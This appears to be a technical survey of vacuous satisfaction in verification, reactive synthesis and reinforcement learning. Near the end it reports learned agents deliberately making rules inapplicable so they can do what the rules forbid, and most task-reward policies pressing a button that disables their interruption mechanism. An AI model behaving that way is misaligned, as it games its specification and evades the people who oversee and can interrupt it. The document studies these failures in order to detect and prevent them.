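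They therefore count a part as idle only if it is idle in the model and in every model that is *bisimilar* to it, meaning that every step in one model can be matched by a step in the other. Detecting this *bisimulation vacuity* takes exponential time in the worst case for CTL and doubly exponential time for CTL*, but for passing formulas that use only "on all paths", the problem reduces to ordinary model checking. When a part occurs only once, all these definitions give the same result as IBM's original one, so an engineer whose rules never repeat a signal can ignore the differences.

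### Parts that are idle only together

Even when each part of a formula occurs only once, testing the parts separately can hide why the formula passes vacuously. In *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?*, Gurfinkel and Chechik discuss the formula AG(p → (q ∨ r)). Let p be "the door is open", q "the light is on" and r "the buzzer is on". In one building, the light and the buzzer are both on whenever the door is open, while in another the door never opens.

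| Building | q ← false | r ← false | q and r ← false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and buzzer both respond | holds | holds | fails |
| Door never opens | holds | holds | holds |

A tool that replaces one part at a time reports for both buildings that the light and the buzzer are idle. In the first building, this means only that either signal would be enough on its own. In the second, nobody has tested the response to an open door. Replacing both parts at once distinguishes the two cases. A formula is *mutually vacuous* in a set of parts if no simultaneous replacement of those parts can change the verdict.

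Gurfinkel and Chechik wanted a tool to report these degrees of vacuity in one answer. For example, it might report that a formula is true, that a and b are idle together, that c and d are idle only separately, and that e matters. To check a single part, their method replaces it with a third truth value, M for "matters", and evaluates the formula. "True and M" gives M, because the verdict depends on the part, whereas "false and M" gives false, because the part can make no difference. A result of M means that the part matters, while a result of true or false means that the part is idle and is also the formula's verdict. Checking several parts requires a logic with more truth values, which record the combinations.

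Finding every mutually idle set among n basic facts can take up to 3ⁿ ordinary model-checking runs, or 59,049 for ten facts. The paper conjectures that a model checker that handled the extra truth values directly would make the problem manageable.

### Does a vacuous pass always mean a fault?

The IBM group reported that vacuous passes *always* pointed to a real problem. Ben-David, who co-wrote the IBM paper, and colleagues later cited studies that contradict this. They added that some definitions need slow algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for results of no interest.

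Both observations can be correct, because they concern different sets of passes. IBM tested one part per formula, usually in the first runs of a new design, when the environment was most likely to be wrong. Purandare and Somenzi remark that such a drastic change to a formula is unlikely to expose anything but a major flaw. A tool that replaces every basic fact also catches smaller flaws, along with harmless wording like that in the philosophers' rule. Purandare and Somenzi say that most of the vacuous passes they found led to better verification, but they include cases in which the design was correct and they only found a stronger rule. Of their 2,880 altered formulas, 547 held, and they do not say how many of those an engineer would have dismissed. Flaisher reports that vacuity checks at Intel uncovered wrong assumptions, design bugs and inaccurate properties, and that the team considered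 no verification task complete without the checks. That is good evidence that the checks are worth running, but it doesn't show how many of their reports were noise.

Ben-David and colleagues propose looking only for *temporal antecedent failure*, which extends antecedent failure to triggers that unfold over several steps. In the bus rule from the previous section, a request followed by a grant one step later must lead to data one step after that. A model checker can translate this rule into an automaton, a small machine that follows an execution and tracks how much of the pattern has occurred. If no execution takes the automaton past "request seen", the requirement about data has never applied. The model checker can get this information from the automaton it already built to check the rule, and they measured a negligible increase in running time. In their experience, this kind of vacuity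 always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property.

Because the multiplier's trigger did occur, a search limited to antecedent failure would have missed the overflow bug, just as it misses a stuck acknowledgement line.

Another option is to keep the broad check and sort its results. Ben-David and Kupferman (2013), in *A framework for ranking vacuity results*, note that users find some results merely "interesting to know" and others meaningless. They rank each result by the probability that the altered formula would hold in a random execution. If a coin flip sets each signal at each step, replacing ack with false in G(request → F ack) gives "no request ever occurs", which has probability 0 because a request will almost surely come eventually. Replacing request with true gives "acknowledgements keep coming forever", which has probability 1. A chip that satisfies the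 first formula is behaving very unusually, so an engineer should look at that result first. The stuck acknowledgement line would also rank high, because the probability that a signal stays on at every step is 0.

### Vacuity without a system

The philosophers' rule contained a detail that cannot matter in any system that stores the chopsticks as separate bits, and an engineer could have found it without a model. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues study this problem, which matters most when engineers or a synthesis tool build the system from the specification.

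They call an LTL formula φ *inherently vacuous* if it has a part ψ for which

$$\varphi \equiv \forall x.\ \varphi[\psi \leftarrow x].$$

The right-hand side is the strengthened formula from trace vacuity. Normally it asks for more than φ does. If the two are equivalent, ψ adds nothing to the meaning. For example,

$$G(busy \rightarrow F\,grant) \land G(\neg busy \rightarrow F\,grant)$$

promises a grant whether or not the system is busy, so it means the same as GF grant, and busy has no effect. The redundancy is obvious here, but Fisman and colleagues argue that in longer specifications designers can easily lose track of how the signals relate.

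One might also define inherent vacuity by saying that every system that satisfies φ satisfies it vacuously. Fisman and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to requiring a single part to be idle in all of those systems, even though it allows the idle part to differ from one system to another. Suppose every system that satisfies φ does so vacuously, but no single part is idle in all of them. Then for each part ψᵢ there is a system Kᵢ that satisfies φ and in which ψᵢ matters. Combine these systems into one system K that can start in any of them. Every path of K belongs to some Kᵢ, so K satisfies φ. But each part matters on some path of K, so K satisfies φ non-vacuously, which is a contradiction.

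The argument applies only to systems with more than one possible execution. If a system has only one, p ∨ q can hold only vacuously, because whichever of p and q is true at the start makes the other unnecessary. Yet deleting either one would change the formula's meaning.

To test a part ψ of a formula φ, a tool looks for an execution that satisfies φ but violates φ[ψ ← x] for some sequence of values of x. If none exists, φ is inherently vacuous in ψ. This is a satisfiability question, so in the worst case it is no harder than checking whether any execution can satisfy a formula, a basic check on any specification.

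The test finds only faults in how a formula is written. AG(request → AX ack) passes the test because it cannot be simplified, but it will still hold vacuously if an engineer later ties the request line to zero. An inherently vacuous formula may be harmless, like the philosophers' rule, or it may show that its author meant something stronger. For example, a designer who mentioned busy twice in the formula about grants may well have wanted the two cases to differ.

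Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, tested the idea on GR(1), a class of specifications from which tools can automatically build controllers. They found that vacuities were common in benchmark specifications from the literature and that deleting the vacuous elements could significantly shorten the time needed to build a controller. Their tool also isolates a *vacuity core*, which helps engineers locate the cause of a vacuity.

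## A controller that satisfies its contract by breaking its assumptions

A model checker checks an existing design. In *reactive synthesis*, an engineer writes only the specification, and an algorithm either builds a controller that satisfies it or reports that none exists. The algorithm may return any controller that satisfies the specification, including one that does so vacuously. Vacuous satisfaction can therefore occur without a design mistake such as a wiring error or a forgotten reset.

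Most specifications for synthesis require the controller to meet its guarantees only if certain assumptions about the environment hold. Engineers need the assumptions because few controllers can do their job in every possible environment. But a controller can often influence its environment, and then it can satisfy the specification by making an assumption false. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a football coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured, and then injures a player in the last few minutes.

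### Synthesis as a game

Synthesis algorithms treat the problem as a game between the system and its environment. In each round the environment picks the inputs, such as whether a door is open, and the system picks the outputs, such as where a robot moves. A play goes on forever, and the system wins if the resulting sequence satisfies the specification. A *strategy* fixes the system's move after every possible history. A strategy is a correct controller if the system wins by following it, whatever the environment does.

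For specifications in full LTL, finding such a strategy can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", is a more manageable class. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, give its winning condition as

$$(GF\,p_1 \land \dots \land GF\,p_m) \rightarrow (GF\,q_1 \land \dots \land GF\,q_n).$$

GF p means that p holds infinitely often. If every assumption p₁ to pₘ holds infinitely often, then so must every guarantee q₁ to qₙ. These are *liveness* conditions, which require something to keep happening. GR(1) specifications also contain *safety* conditions, which forbid particular steps, such as moving through a closed door. Solving a GR(1) game takes a number of operations on sets of states that is quadratic in the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of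 signals.

### Locking the door

Suppose a delivery robot waits outside a room with an automatic door, under the contract

$$GF\,open \rightarrow GF\,delivered.$$

In each round, the building opens the door or keeps it closed, and then the robot acts. If the door is open, the robot can deliver a parcel or wait. If the door is closed, the robot can wait or lock it permanently. The game starts with the door closed and the robot to move.

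If the robot locks the door on its first move, the door never opens. GF open is then false, so the conditional is true and the robot wins every play without delivering a parcel. The intended strategy, to wait at a closed door and deliver at an open one, also wins, so the specification accepts both. The vacuity test from hardware verification separates them by replacing "delivered" with false. The specification then becomes "the door opens only finitely often", which holds for the robot that locks the door and fails for the one that waits.

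The standard algorithm in fact picks the lock. Let D be the positions in which the robot has just delivered and O those in which the door is open, and let Pre(S) be the positions from which the robot can make sure that the next position lies in S. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give the winning positions for one assumption and one guarantee as

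$$\nu Z.\ \mu Y.\ \nu X.\ \big(D \cap Pre(Z)\big) \cup Pre(Y) \cup \big(\overline{O} \cap Pre(X)\big).$$

The symbol μ means "start with no positions and add positions until nothing changes", and ν means "start with all positions and remove positions until nothing changes". A position is winning if the robot has just delivered and can go on winning, if the robot can get closer to a delivery, or if the door is not open and the robot can stay among such waiting positions.

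On the door game, Y grows in two passes. The last column shows when an improved algorithm, explained below, adds each position.

| Position | Standard algorithm | Majumdar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery just made | pass 1 | pass 1 |
| Door locked | pass 1 | never |
| Door closed, robot to move | pass 1, by locking | pass 2, by waiting |
| Door open, robot to move | pass 2 | pass 2 |
| Door unlocked, building to move | pass 2 | pass 2 |

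The first pass finds the positions in which the robot has just delivered and those from which it can prevent the door from ever opening. The position with the door closed is among them because the robot can lock the door. Waiting does not qualify yet, because the building might open the door in the next round. The tool then builds its strategy from the moves it found earliest. Preferring those moves normally stops a robot from wandering without reaching its goal, but here it makes the robot lock the door.

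Majumdar and colleagues got a similar result from slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool. Their robot has to keep visiting two corners of a six-cell maze, on the assumption that a moving obstacle keeps visiting the other two. In the strategy that slugs produced, the robot moves into one of the obstacle's corners or the middle passage and stays there forever. This prevents the obstacle from visiting both of its corners, so the assumption fails and the robot no longer has to keep visiting its own.

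The assumptions often describe people or other machines. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) gives the example of a flight stabilizer that adds small forces to the pilot's and guarantees a smooth ride if the pilot's inputs are well behaved. The stabilizer could meet its specification by adding forces that provoke the pilot into making badly behaved inputs.

### Specifications that invite the trick

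Forbidding the robot to lock doors removes one way to break the assumptions, but *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) argues that such cases can be numerous and hard to find, and that listing them all defeats the purpose of synthesis. Its own example, which has no lock, assumes that the door opens infinitely often and that it never opens while the robot stands near the inside of it. A robot that stands there forever makes these assumptions contradict each other, even though the second sounds like a sensible safety rule. Requiring deliveries unconditionally doesn't work either, since no robot can deliver through a door that the building never opens.

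The 2014 survey by Bloem and colleagues cites *Revisiting Synthesis of GR(1) Specifications* (Klein and Pnueli, 2010) on this problem and on *strict implication*, the stricter reading of "if" that GR(1) synthesis uses. Under strict implication, the system must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. Suppose a system must grant every request in the next step, assuming that requests come infinitely often and that no request comes again before a grant. A system that never grants anything forces the environment to break one of these assumptions. It therefore satisfies the specification under an ordinary conditional, but it fails under strict implication because it missed a grant before the environment broke any assumption.

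But if the system only has to grant each request *eventually*, no single step breaks the guarantee, and the system can again satisfy its specification by refusing all grants. The robot's contract has the same loophole because it sets no deadline for a delivery.

Maoz and Ringert (2018), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, call a specification *non-well-separated* if a controller can satisfy it by preventing the environment from satisfying the assumptions, without satisfying the guarantees. The 2014 survey describes a simple condition that is sufficient to avoid such controllers, which is that the environment can satisfy the assumptions whatever the system does. This can be checked by swapping the roles of the players. The door contract fails the check because the robot can lock the door. The survey calls this condition rather strong. Rejecting every specification that fails it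 would rule out the door contract, even though a good controller exists for that contract.

Checking the specification warns the engineer before any controller exists, but the engineer still has to fix the specification. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) presents a quick way to detect the problem and a way to synthesize "kind" controllers, which never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even when they could.

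Other researchers study the assumptions themselves. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) shows how to compute assumptions that make an impossible specification achievable while restricting the environment as little as possible. Minimal safety assumptions can be computed efficiently, but finding a minimal set of liveness assumptions is NP-hard. A recent doctoral thesis, *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nayak, 2026), studies the assumptions that controllers of physical systems rely on.

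### Keeping the assumptions possible

Ehlers and colleagues and Majumdar and colleagues leave the specification alone and restrict the strategy. Whatever has happened so far, the environment must still have some way to continue that satisfies its assumptions. For the robot this amounts to the CTL formula

$$AG\,EF\,open,$$

which requires that from every reachable state, some path leads to an open door. Locking the door violates it at once. Waiting doesn't, even if the building happens to keep the door closed forever, because the building could have opened it.

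No LTL formula can express this requirement in general, because LTL formulas are evaluated on each path separately. In both a play with a locked door and a play with an idle building, the door stays closed and no parcel arrives, so the two are identical if we look only at the door and the parcels. They differ in what else could have happened. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that rewriting the GR(1) specification cannot "compile away" the requirement, so they changed the algorithm.

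They add a fourth, innermost fixed point, W, and replace the waiting condition Pre(X) in the formula above with two requirements. At least one possible next position must lie in W, and the robot must be able to keep the play inside W or among the allowed waiting positions. W starts with the positions where there is a delivery or guaranteed progress towards one, and grows backwards from them, so every waiting position in W has a route to a delivery. The locked-door position has no such route and is therefore not in W, so the robot's only winning move at the closed door is to wait.

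The guarantee that the assumptions stay possible also requires that every play with infinitely many deliveries has infinitely many open doors. The robot meets this condition because it can't deliver without an open door. When the condition doesn't hold, the tool can add the assumptions to the list of guarantees. This doesn't change the original obligation, because "if A then G" is logically equivalent to "if A then both A and G". The running time stays quadratic in the number of states, as for ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

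Ehlers and colleagues build the same kind of controller in a different way. They delete every move that would leave the environment without a legal reply. Then they require a path from each waiting position towards the system's next goal, and a path from each winning position to every environment goal. Without the last requirement, the robot might needlessly block assumptions that it doesn't need for its current mission.

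They ran both methods on a laptop. For a robot and an obstacle in a workspace of 15 by 8 cells, ordinary synthesis took 0.8 seconds and cooperative synthesis took 1.3. For a maze of 32 by 32 cells with a door, ordinary synthesis took about 28 seconds, while cooperative synthesis took about 464 and used nearly three times as much memory. Both methods have the same worst-case complexity, but that can hide large differences in running time, such as this 17-fold slowdown. Still, under eight minutes is tolerable for a computation that an engineer runs once, before the robot starts work.

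A cooperative controller does not always exist. If the environment can get itself into a position where it has no legal move, no controller strategy can ensure that the environment's assumptions can still be met. Ehlers and colleagues suggest also computing an ordinary strategy, and switching from it to the cooperative one whenever play reaches a position where cooperation is possible.

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* extends the idea to LTL and to several degrees of cooperation. In its example, an IT provider promises that whenever a customer's computer breaks, it will either replace the computer or repair it and provide free printing supplies. The contract assumes that every traffic blockade eventually clears, but does not mention that the provider can block the road itself.

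| Provider's behaviour | The promise | The assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the road and does nothing else | broken once the computer fails | impossible |
| Blocks the road but keeps sending supplies | kept if the computer recovers by itself | impossible |
| Sends a technician with supplies | kept if the assumptions hold | possible |
| Keeps sending new computers but blocks the road | always kept | impossible |
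| Keeps sending new computers, leaves the road alone | always kept | possible |

All five behaviours satisfy the contract. The last is the best, but neither the technician nor the provider who sends computers while blocking the road ranks above the other, because one does better on the assumptions and the other on the promise. Bloem and colleagues start from 128 combinations of such requirements and find that only 15 differ in meaning, one of them trivial. Their algorithm builds a controller at the highest achievable level, and the controller moves to a higher level during operation if the environment is helpful. The algorithm takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, like ordinary LTL synthesis. Ehlers and colleagues consider that too slow for robotics, so they developed the GR(1) version.

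### Requiring interesting witnesses

These methods protect the assumptions, but a controller can also satisfy its specification vacuously without breaking them. For example, a controller that grants at every step satisfies G(request → F grant) but ignores the requests, like the chip whose acknowledgement line was stuck at 1. A model checker would detect this after synthesis, but *non-vacuous synthesis* makes the vacuity check part of the search for a controller. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) argues that a good synthesis procedure would construct a non-vacuous implementation.

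The tool therefore looks for a controller that satisfies

$$A\,\varphi \;\land\; \bigwedge_{\psi} E\,\neg\varphi[\psi \leftarrow \bot],$$

where ψ ranges over the basic parts of φ, and ⊥ stands for whichever constant makes the formula hardest to satisfy. Every path must satisfy the specification, and for each part there must be an interesting witness, a path that violates the strengthened version. Replacing request with true turns the request rule into GF grant, so one witness has to be a path on which the grants eventually stop. This rules out the controller that always grants.

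The other replacement, which substitutes false for grant, requires only a path that contains a request. Every synthesized controller has such a path, because the environment controls when requests arrive. The check that exposed the chip with its request line tied to zero therefore provides no new information about a synthesized controller.

The witnesses require a property to hold on some path, which LTL cannot express. *Bounded synthesis* can be extended to handle such requirements. This method fixes the number of states and uses a constraint solver to choose the controller's transitions and outputs. The solver must show that no path violates the specification and, for each witness, find one path that has the required property. *Bounded Synthesis for Streett, Rabin, and CTL∗* (Khalimov and Bloem, 2017) extends the method to all of CTL*, so a tool can combine both kinds of requirement.

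"Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems" tests its method on three small arbiters, circuits that share a resource between two clients. Each test deletes parts of a complete specification, such as the rule against unnecessary grants, and runs the tool on what remains. In all three cases the tool found a controller that also satisfied the deleted parts, sometimes only after several rounds of searching for a controller with more witnesses. Nothing guarantees this result. Some specifications also have no best controller, because for every controller there is a larger one with more witnesses.

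The door shows how this remedy differs from keeping the assumptions possible. Suppose the robot could also deliver through a hatch in the wall, and compare four controllers:

| Controller | Contract | A witness for each part | Assumption always possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks the door at once | passes | fails | fails |
| Waits once, then delivers at an open door and locks a closed one | passes | passes | fails |
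| Waits at a closed door, delivers at an open one | passes | passes | passes |
| Always uses the hatch, leaves the door alone | passes | fails | passes |

The second robot passes the witness test because of a single path, on which the building opens the door in every round after the first. Bloem and colleagues left requirements of this kind out of their main hierarchy because they stop constraining the system once the environment departs from the one good path. Requiring a good continuation from *every* reachable state fixes this.

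The robot with the hatch fails the witness test because its deliveries don't depend on the door. The engineer would presumably be happy with it, and the cooperation hierarchy ranks it above the robot that waits. An arbiter that grants without requests also acts independently of its trigger, but the engineer would probably object to that. The formula has the same "if" in both cases, so the test cannot tell them apart.

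Someone who knows what the system is for has to make that choice. *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) lets the user supply example executions alongside the formula, and the synthesis algorithm generalizes from them. It also suggests combining the two methods by having the tool generate witnesses and the user mark each one as desirable or not.

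## A learned policy that never exercises a clause

A synthesis algorithm derives its controller from the specification. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, and the specification may shape the training or only be used to check the result. The program follows a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each state. Each step yields a numerical *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per *episode*, which is one run from start to finish.

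Researchers usually report how often a trained policy satisfies its temporal formula and how much reward it collects. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, argues that both figures can be perfect even when one clause of the formula played no part. In hardware verification, a formula is vacuous relative to a fixed model. For learned policies, the environment is fixed but the policy varies between training runs, so the same formula can hold vacuously for one policy and non-vacuously for another.

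### Two routes across the ice

FrozenLake is a standard practice problem in which an agent crosses a grid from a start square to a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani labels one square "act" and another "reset", and uses the formula

$$F\,goal \land G\,\neg hole \land G(act \rightarrow F\,reset).$$

The agent must reach the goal, never enter a hole, and eventually visit reset after visiting act. Episodes have a fixed length, so "eventually" means before the episode ends.

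Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses act and later reset, while the other never touches act. Both earn the same reward and satisfy the formula, so they look the same in the usual report. The replacement test from hardware verification distinguishes them by replacing reset with false, which turns the last clause into "act never happens". Only the route that avoids act still satisfies the formula.

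The robot that locked the door also prevented a trigger from occurring, but by breaking an assumption about its environment. The FrozenLake formula contains no such assumption, and it doesn't specify whether the agent should visit act.

### Vacuity as a share of successful episodes

A policy can behave differently from one episode to the next, so Bacchiani measures vacuity as a probability. For a policy π and a part ψ of the formula φ, the *conditional vacuity score* is

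$$V_\psi(\pi) = \Pr\big[\,\tau \models \varphi[\psi \leftarrow \bot] \;\big|\; \tau \models \varphi\,\big],$$

where τ is an episode and ⊥ is the constant that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. The score is the share of successful episodes that would still have succeeded if the agent had been unable to rely on ψ. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 of 100 episodes, and 60 of those 80 never touch act. Its score for reset is then 60/80, or 0.75. A policy that never succeeds has no score. Counting only successes matters because a failed episode also fails the strengthened formula, which would make an incompetent policy look as if it were exercising the clause.

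The environment may make a high score unavoidable. If a wall surrounded the act square, every successful policy would score 1. Bacchiani therefore also computes an *environmental floor*, the lowest score possible for a policy that satisfies the formula with at least a chosen probability. The difference between a policy's score and the floor measures the vacuity that the environment did not force.

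One way to find the floor is linear programming. The unknowns are how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. A state in this calculation includes both the agent's square and whatever part of the formula it still has to satisfy, such as an outstanding visit to reset. The score is a ratio of two probabilities, which a linear program cannot minimize directly. But for a fixed number v, the requirement that the score be at most v is linear:

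$$\Pr\big[\tau \models \varphi[\psi \leftarrow \bot]\big] \le v \cdot \Pr[\tau \models \varphi].$$

The strengthened formula implies φ, so the left side needs no separate condition that φ holds. A binary search over v then finds the floor.

The floor shows what is possible, but a policy can score well above it and still be typical of its kind. To compare a policy with similar ones, Bacchiani uses the *matched-reference excess*, which is the policy's score minus the average score of other learned policies that perform about equally well. Their satisfaction probabilities must be within 0.02 of the policy's own, and their task rewards must differ from its own by no more than 5% of the possible reward range.

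### How the reward changes the route

Bacchiani trained policies with three kinds of reward. The *task-only* reward does not depend on the formula. The *sparse* reward comes at the end of an episode if the formula holds. The *shaped* reward adds feedback at every step about how close the agent is to satisfying the formula. All the policies were trained with Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected future reward for each action in each state. Bacchiani ran each method with 50 random seeds, which fix the chance events during training. The worlds were small enough to compute the best possible result exactly, so Bacchiani could check whether each run had reached it.

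In FrozenLake the floor for reset is 0, since the route through act and reset is as good as any other. The methods nevertheless produced different habits:

| Reward | Mean excess | 95% interval | Policies that avoid act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Task-only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The counts in the last column follow from the published figures. Moves in this grid are deterministic, so a policy that always takes its top-rated action follows a single path and scores either 0 or 1. Bacchiani reports that 44 of the sparse policies had a positive excess. If all 149 successful policies are compared with one another, only the counts shown reproduce the three averages. The remaining task-only policy never satisfied the formula, so it has no score.

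The sparse and shaped rewards have the same best policies, as a proof below shows, and neither reward favours either route. The gap between 44 and 24 must therefore come from how the learner reaches a good policy. A plausible reason, which the experiment does not test, is that under the sparse reward an exploring agent gets nothing if it steps on act and then misses reset. Its early successes would then come mostly from the other route, whereas the shaped reward could give it credit for approaching reset.

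Bacchiani reran the experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, with a different learning algorithm, and with other learning settings, to check that the result did not depend on one configuration. But FrozenLake is the only environment in the study where equally good policies differed in vacuity depending on how they were trained.

### Clauses that no method exercised

In Taxi, another standard problem, the agent picks up a passenger and drops them off. Bacchiani added a clause that requires a visit to a maintenance location after a maintenance warning. All the policies avoided the situation that triggers the warning, whichever reward they had trained on, so they satisfied the clause without having to make the visit. Bacchiani calls this *invariance* and advises engineers not to credit the training method for the clause's satisfaction. The evidence is thinner than for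 FrozenLake, with only five seeds per method. Agreement among fifteen policies also doesn't prove that the environment forces the result, although a floor of 1 would.

OfficeWorld, where an agent fetches coffee and mail and delivers them to an office, received the same label for a different reason. The clause forbids the agent to touch decorations, and the map has a route around them that adds no steps. Every method found one, so the clause made no visible difference to what the agents learned.

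However, this clause is not vacuous by the replacement test. Replacing "decoration" with true turns "never touch a decoration" into a condition that no episode can meet, so "decoration" affects the formula in every successful episode. The agents complied with the clause, which was idle only in the sense that their training and the map would have led them to avoid decorations anyway. In Taxi, by contrast, the required behaviour never occurred.

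A variant of OfficeWorld lets the agent collect the coffee and the mail in either order. Each order went unused in roughly half the runs, with no clear difference between training methods. This vacuity is harmless, because an agent that always fetches the coffee first doesn't need the other order.

Vacuity can also be the wrong thing to measure, because some policies never satisfy the specification. In one environment, a button disables the agent's interruption mechanism. The formula forbids pressing it, but the task reward favours doing so. In 47 of 50 runs, training on the task reward alone produced a policy that pressed the button. Those policies have no vacuity score because they never satisfied the formula, and the engineer first has to resolve the conflict between the two objectives. In a 9-by-9 grid with coloured squares to visit, the form of the reward determined whether the agent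 learned to satisfy the specification at all. Shaped training found a satisfying policy in all 28 runs, while the other two methods found none, even after a million or more episodes.

### When avoiding the trigger is a fault

A policy that avoids a trigger may be doing the right thing. If the rule is "clean up after a spill", the best agent never spills anything. Bacchiani recommends that engineers prefer the policy that exercises the clause, or add tests that force the trigger, because a policy that avoids the trigger has not shown how it would respond to it. Adding tests seems safer. A test can start the agent next to a spill to see whether it cleans up, so engineers don't have to choose an agent that spills over one that never does.

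Agents can also make a rule inapplicable in order to do what it forbids. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this *norm avoidance*. In one example, a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man, the agent must not eat ghosts, but it may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns extra reward, so the agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts. By moving next to one, it makes the "if" part of the rule "if no orange ghost is beside you, do not eat ghosts" false, so the rule holds vacuously.

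Alcaraz's definition depends on who created the exception and whether the agent needed it. For example, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. If the tram waits at a stop to collect extra passengers, becomes late and then speeds, the agent is responsible for the exception because it could have left on time. A car may drive on the pavement if an obstacle blocks the whole road and no compliant route to its destination exists.

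To discourage norm avoidance, Alcaraz has the agent learn separate estimates for violations, exceptions it creates itself, and reward, and choose actions by considering them in that order. In six small test cases, a policy that only maximized reward behaved as intended in one, the ordered version in four, and a version that also tracks the agent's goals in all six. The method needs labels that mark when a norm no longer applies, and the goal-tracking version also needs to know which states count as goals. Alcaraz decided what counted as correct behaviour, and notes that readers might disagree about one case.

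### Removing the clause and training again

An engineer may also want to know whether a clause influenced training. The obvious experiment is to weaken the clause, train again and compare the policies. In FrozenLake, replacing reset with true removes the last clause and leaves the weaker formula

$$F\,goal \land G\,\neg hole.$$

Both eight-move routes satisfy this formula and the original with certainty, so each is an optimal policy before and after the change. If the two training runs end on different routes, the learner may simply have broken a tie differently.

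Bacchiani proves this in general. If every episode that satisfies a strong formula also satisfies a weak one, then any policy that satisfies the strong formula with probability 1 also satisfies the weak one with probability 1. The sparse reward depends only on whether an episode satisfies the formula, so such a policy is optimal under both.

The result extends to the shaped reward. At each step t, this reward adds the change in a quantity Φ, which measures how close the agent is to satisfying the formula. Over an episode of H steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

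$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} (\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t) = \Phi_H - \Phi_0.$$

The starting term Φ₀ does not depend on the policy. The final term Φ_H takes one value if the episode satisfied the formula and a lower value otherwise. The expected total is therefore c + k·P, where P is the probability of satisfying the formula and c and k are constants with k > 0. A policy maximizes this total exactly when it maximizes P, so the shaped and sparse rewards have the same best policies.

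Differences between training runs can still be meaningful despite the theorem. In the FrozenLake results, two rewards with identical best policies led to different learned behaviour across 50 seeds. If removing a clause consistently changed the learner's route, the edit would have affected learning. But the cause might be a side effect, such as a change in how often an exploring agent happens to earn a reward, rather than the behaviour the clause requires. The theorem also applies only if some policy succeeds with certainty. If chance rules that out, the two formulas can have different best policies.

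Many weakened formulas can be ruled out before applying the theorem. In G(act → F reset), replacing reset with true removes the clause, and so does replacing act with false. Both edits give the same formula, so retraining on it cannot show which part mattered. Bacchiani calls this a *collision*. The screen that rejects collisions also rejects edits that reduce the formula to a constant or make no difference in the given environment.

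Bacchiani applied the syntactic part of the screen to 173 published specifications, 149 from DeepLTL and 24 from work on "reward machines", which encode tasks as automata. Of 4,526 occurrences of formula parts, 3,482 had collisions. Another check flagged 1,297 occurrences as necessary to the whole formula, like "goal" in "eventually reach the goal". Some occurrences had both problems, and only 631, about 14%, passed both checks. Weakening the other 86% is a poor way to find out whether they influenced training, though they may still affect what their specifications require.

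As a control, Bacchiani trained agents on two incompatible objectives in the same FrozenLake grid. One required agents to visit act and the other forbade it. Both were achievable and allowed the same task reward. Agents learned to meet their objective in all 50 runs for each, and the two groups visited clearly different states. The distance between their distributions was 0.618 on a standard measure, against a threshold of 0.026 for differences due to random seeds. This confirms that the method can detect an influence on training, but the test is easy because the objectives require opposite behaviour. It doesn't show whether the method could detect the effect of a single clause like the one about reset.

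### Estimating vacuity from sampled episodes

Bacchiani's exact scores and floors depend on small worlds with a finite number of states. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the lack of rigorous guarantees as a major barrier to deploying policies that run on large neural networks. It separates formal guarantees from probabilistic ones. A vacuity score for a large neural network policy would usually have to be probabilistic.

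The score is fairly easy to estimate because a program can still check each sampled episode exactly. An engineer can run many episodes and count how many successes also satisfy the strengthened formula. A report could give these successes their own category, as *process mining*, the analysis of event logs from business processes, already does. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) classifies each recorded run as violating a rule, satisfying it, or satisfying it vacuously because the triggering activity never occurred.

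Sampled episodes can miss rare triggers. If a clause is idle in 300 independent successful episodes, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it matters in less than about 1% of successes. In Ball and Kupferman's terms for testing, no number of idle episodes can establish strong vacuity, though a single episode in which the clause matters rules it out.

Even a large set of simulations can contain few runs that test a given rule. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes simulations of a car's automatic transmission. One rule forbids shifting from second gear to first and back within 2.5 seconds. Only 11 of 2,000 simulated runs included a shift from second gear to first, so the other 1,989 passed without testing the rule. Two other rules were tested in only 6 and 4 runs out of 2,000. The simulations were part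 of a search for violations, which did not specifically target the conditions that trigger each rule.

The environmental floor is harder to estimate because it concerns every possible policy. Finding one successful policy that exercises the clause shows that the floor is below 1, but a search that finds none may only have been too short. Bacchiani suggests approximate optimization and statistical model checking as substitutes, and notes that the labels would then be statistical claims.

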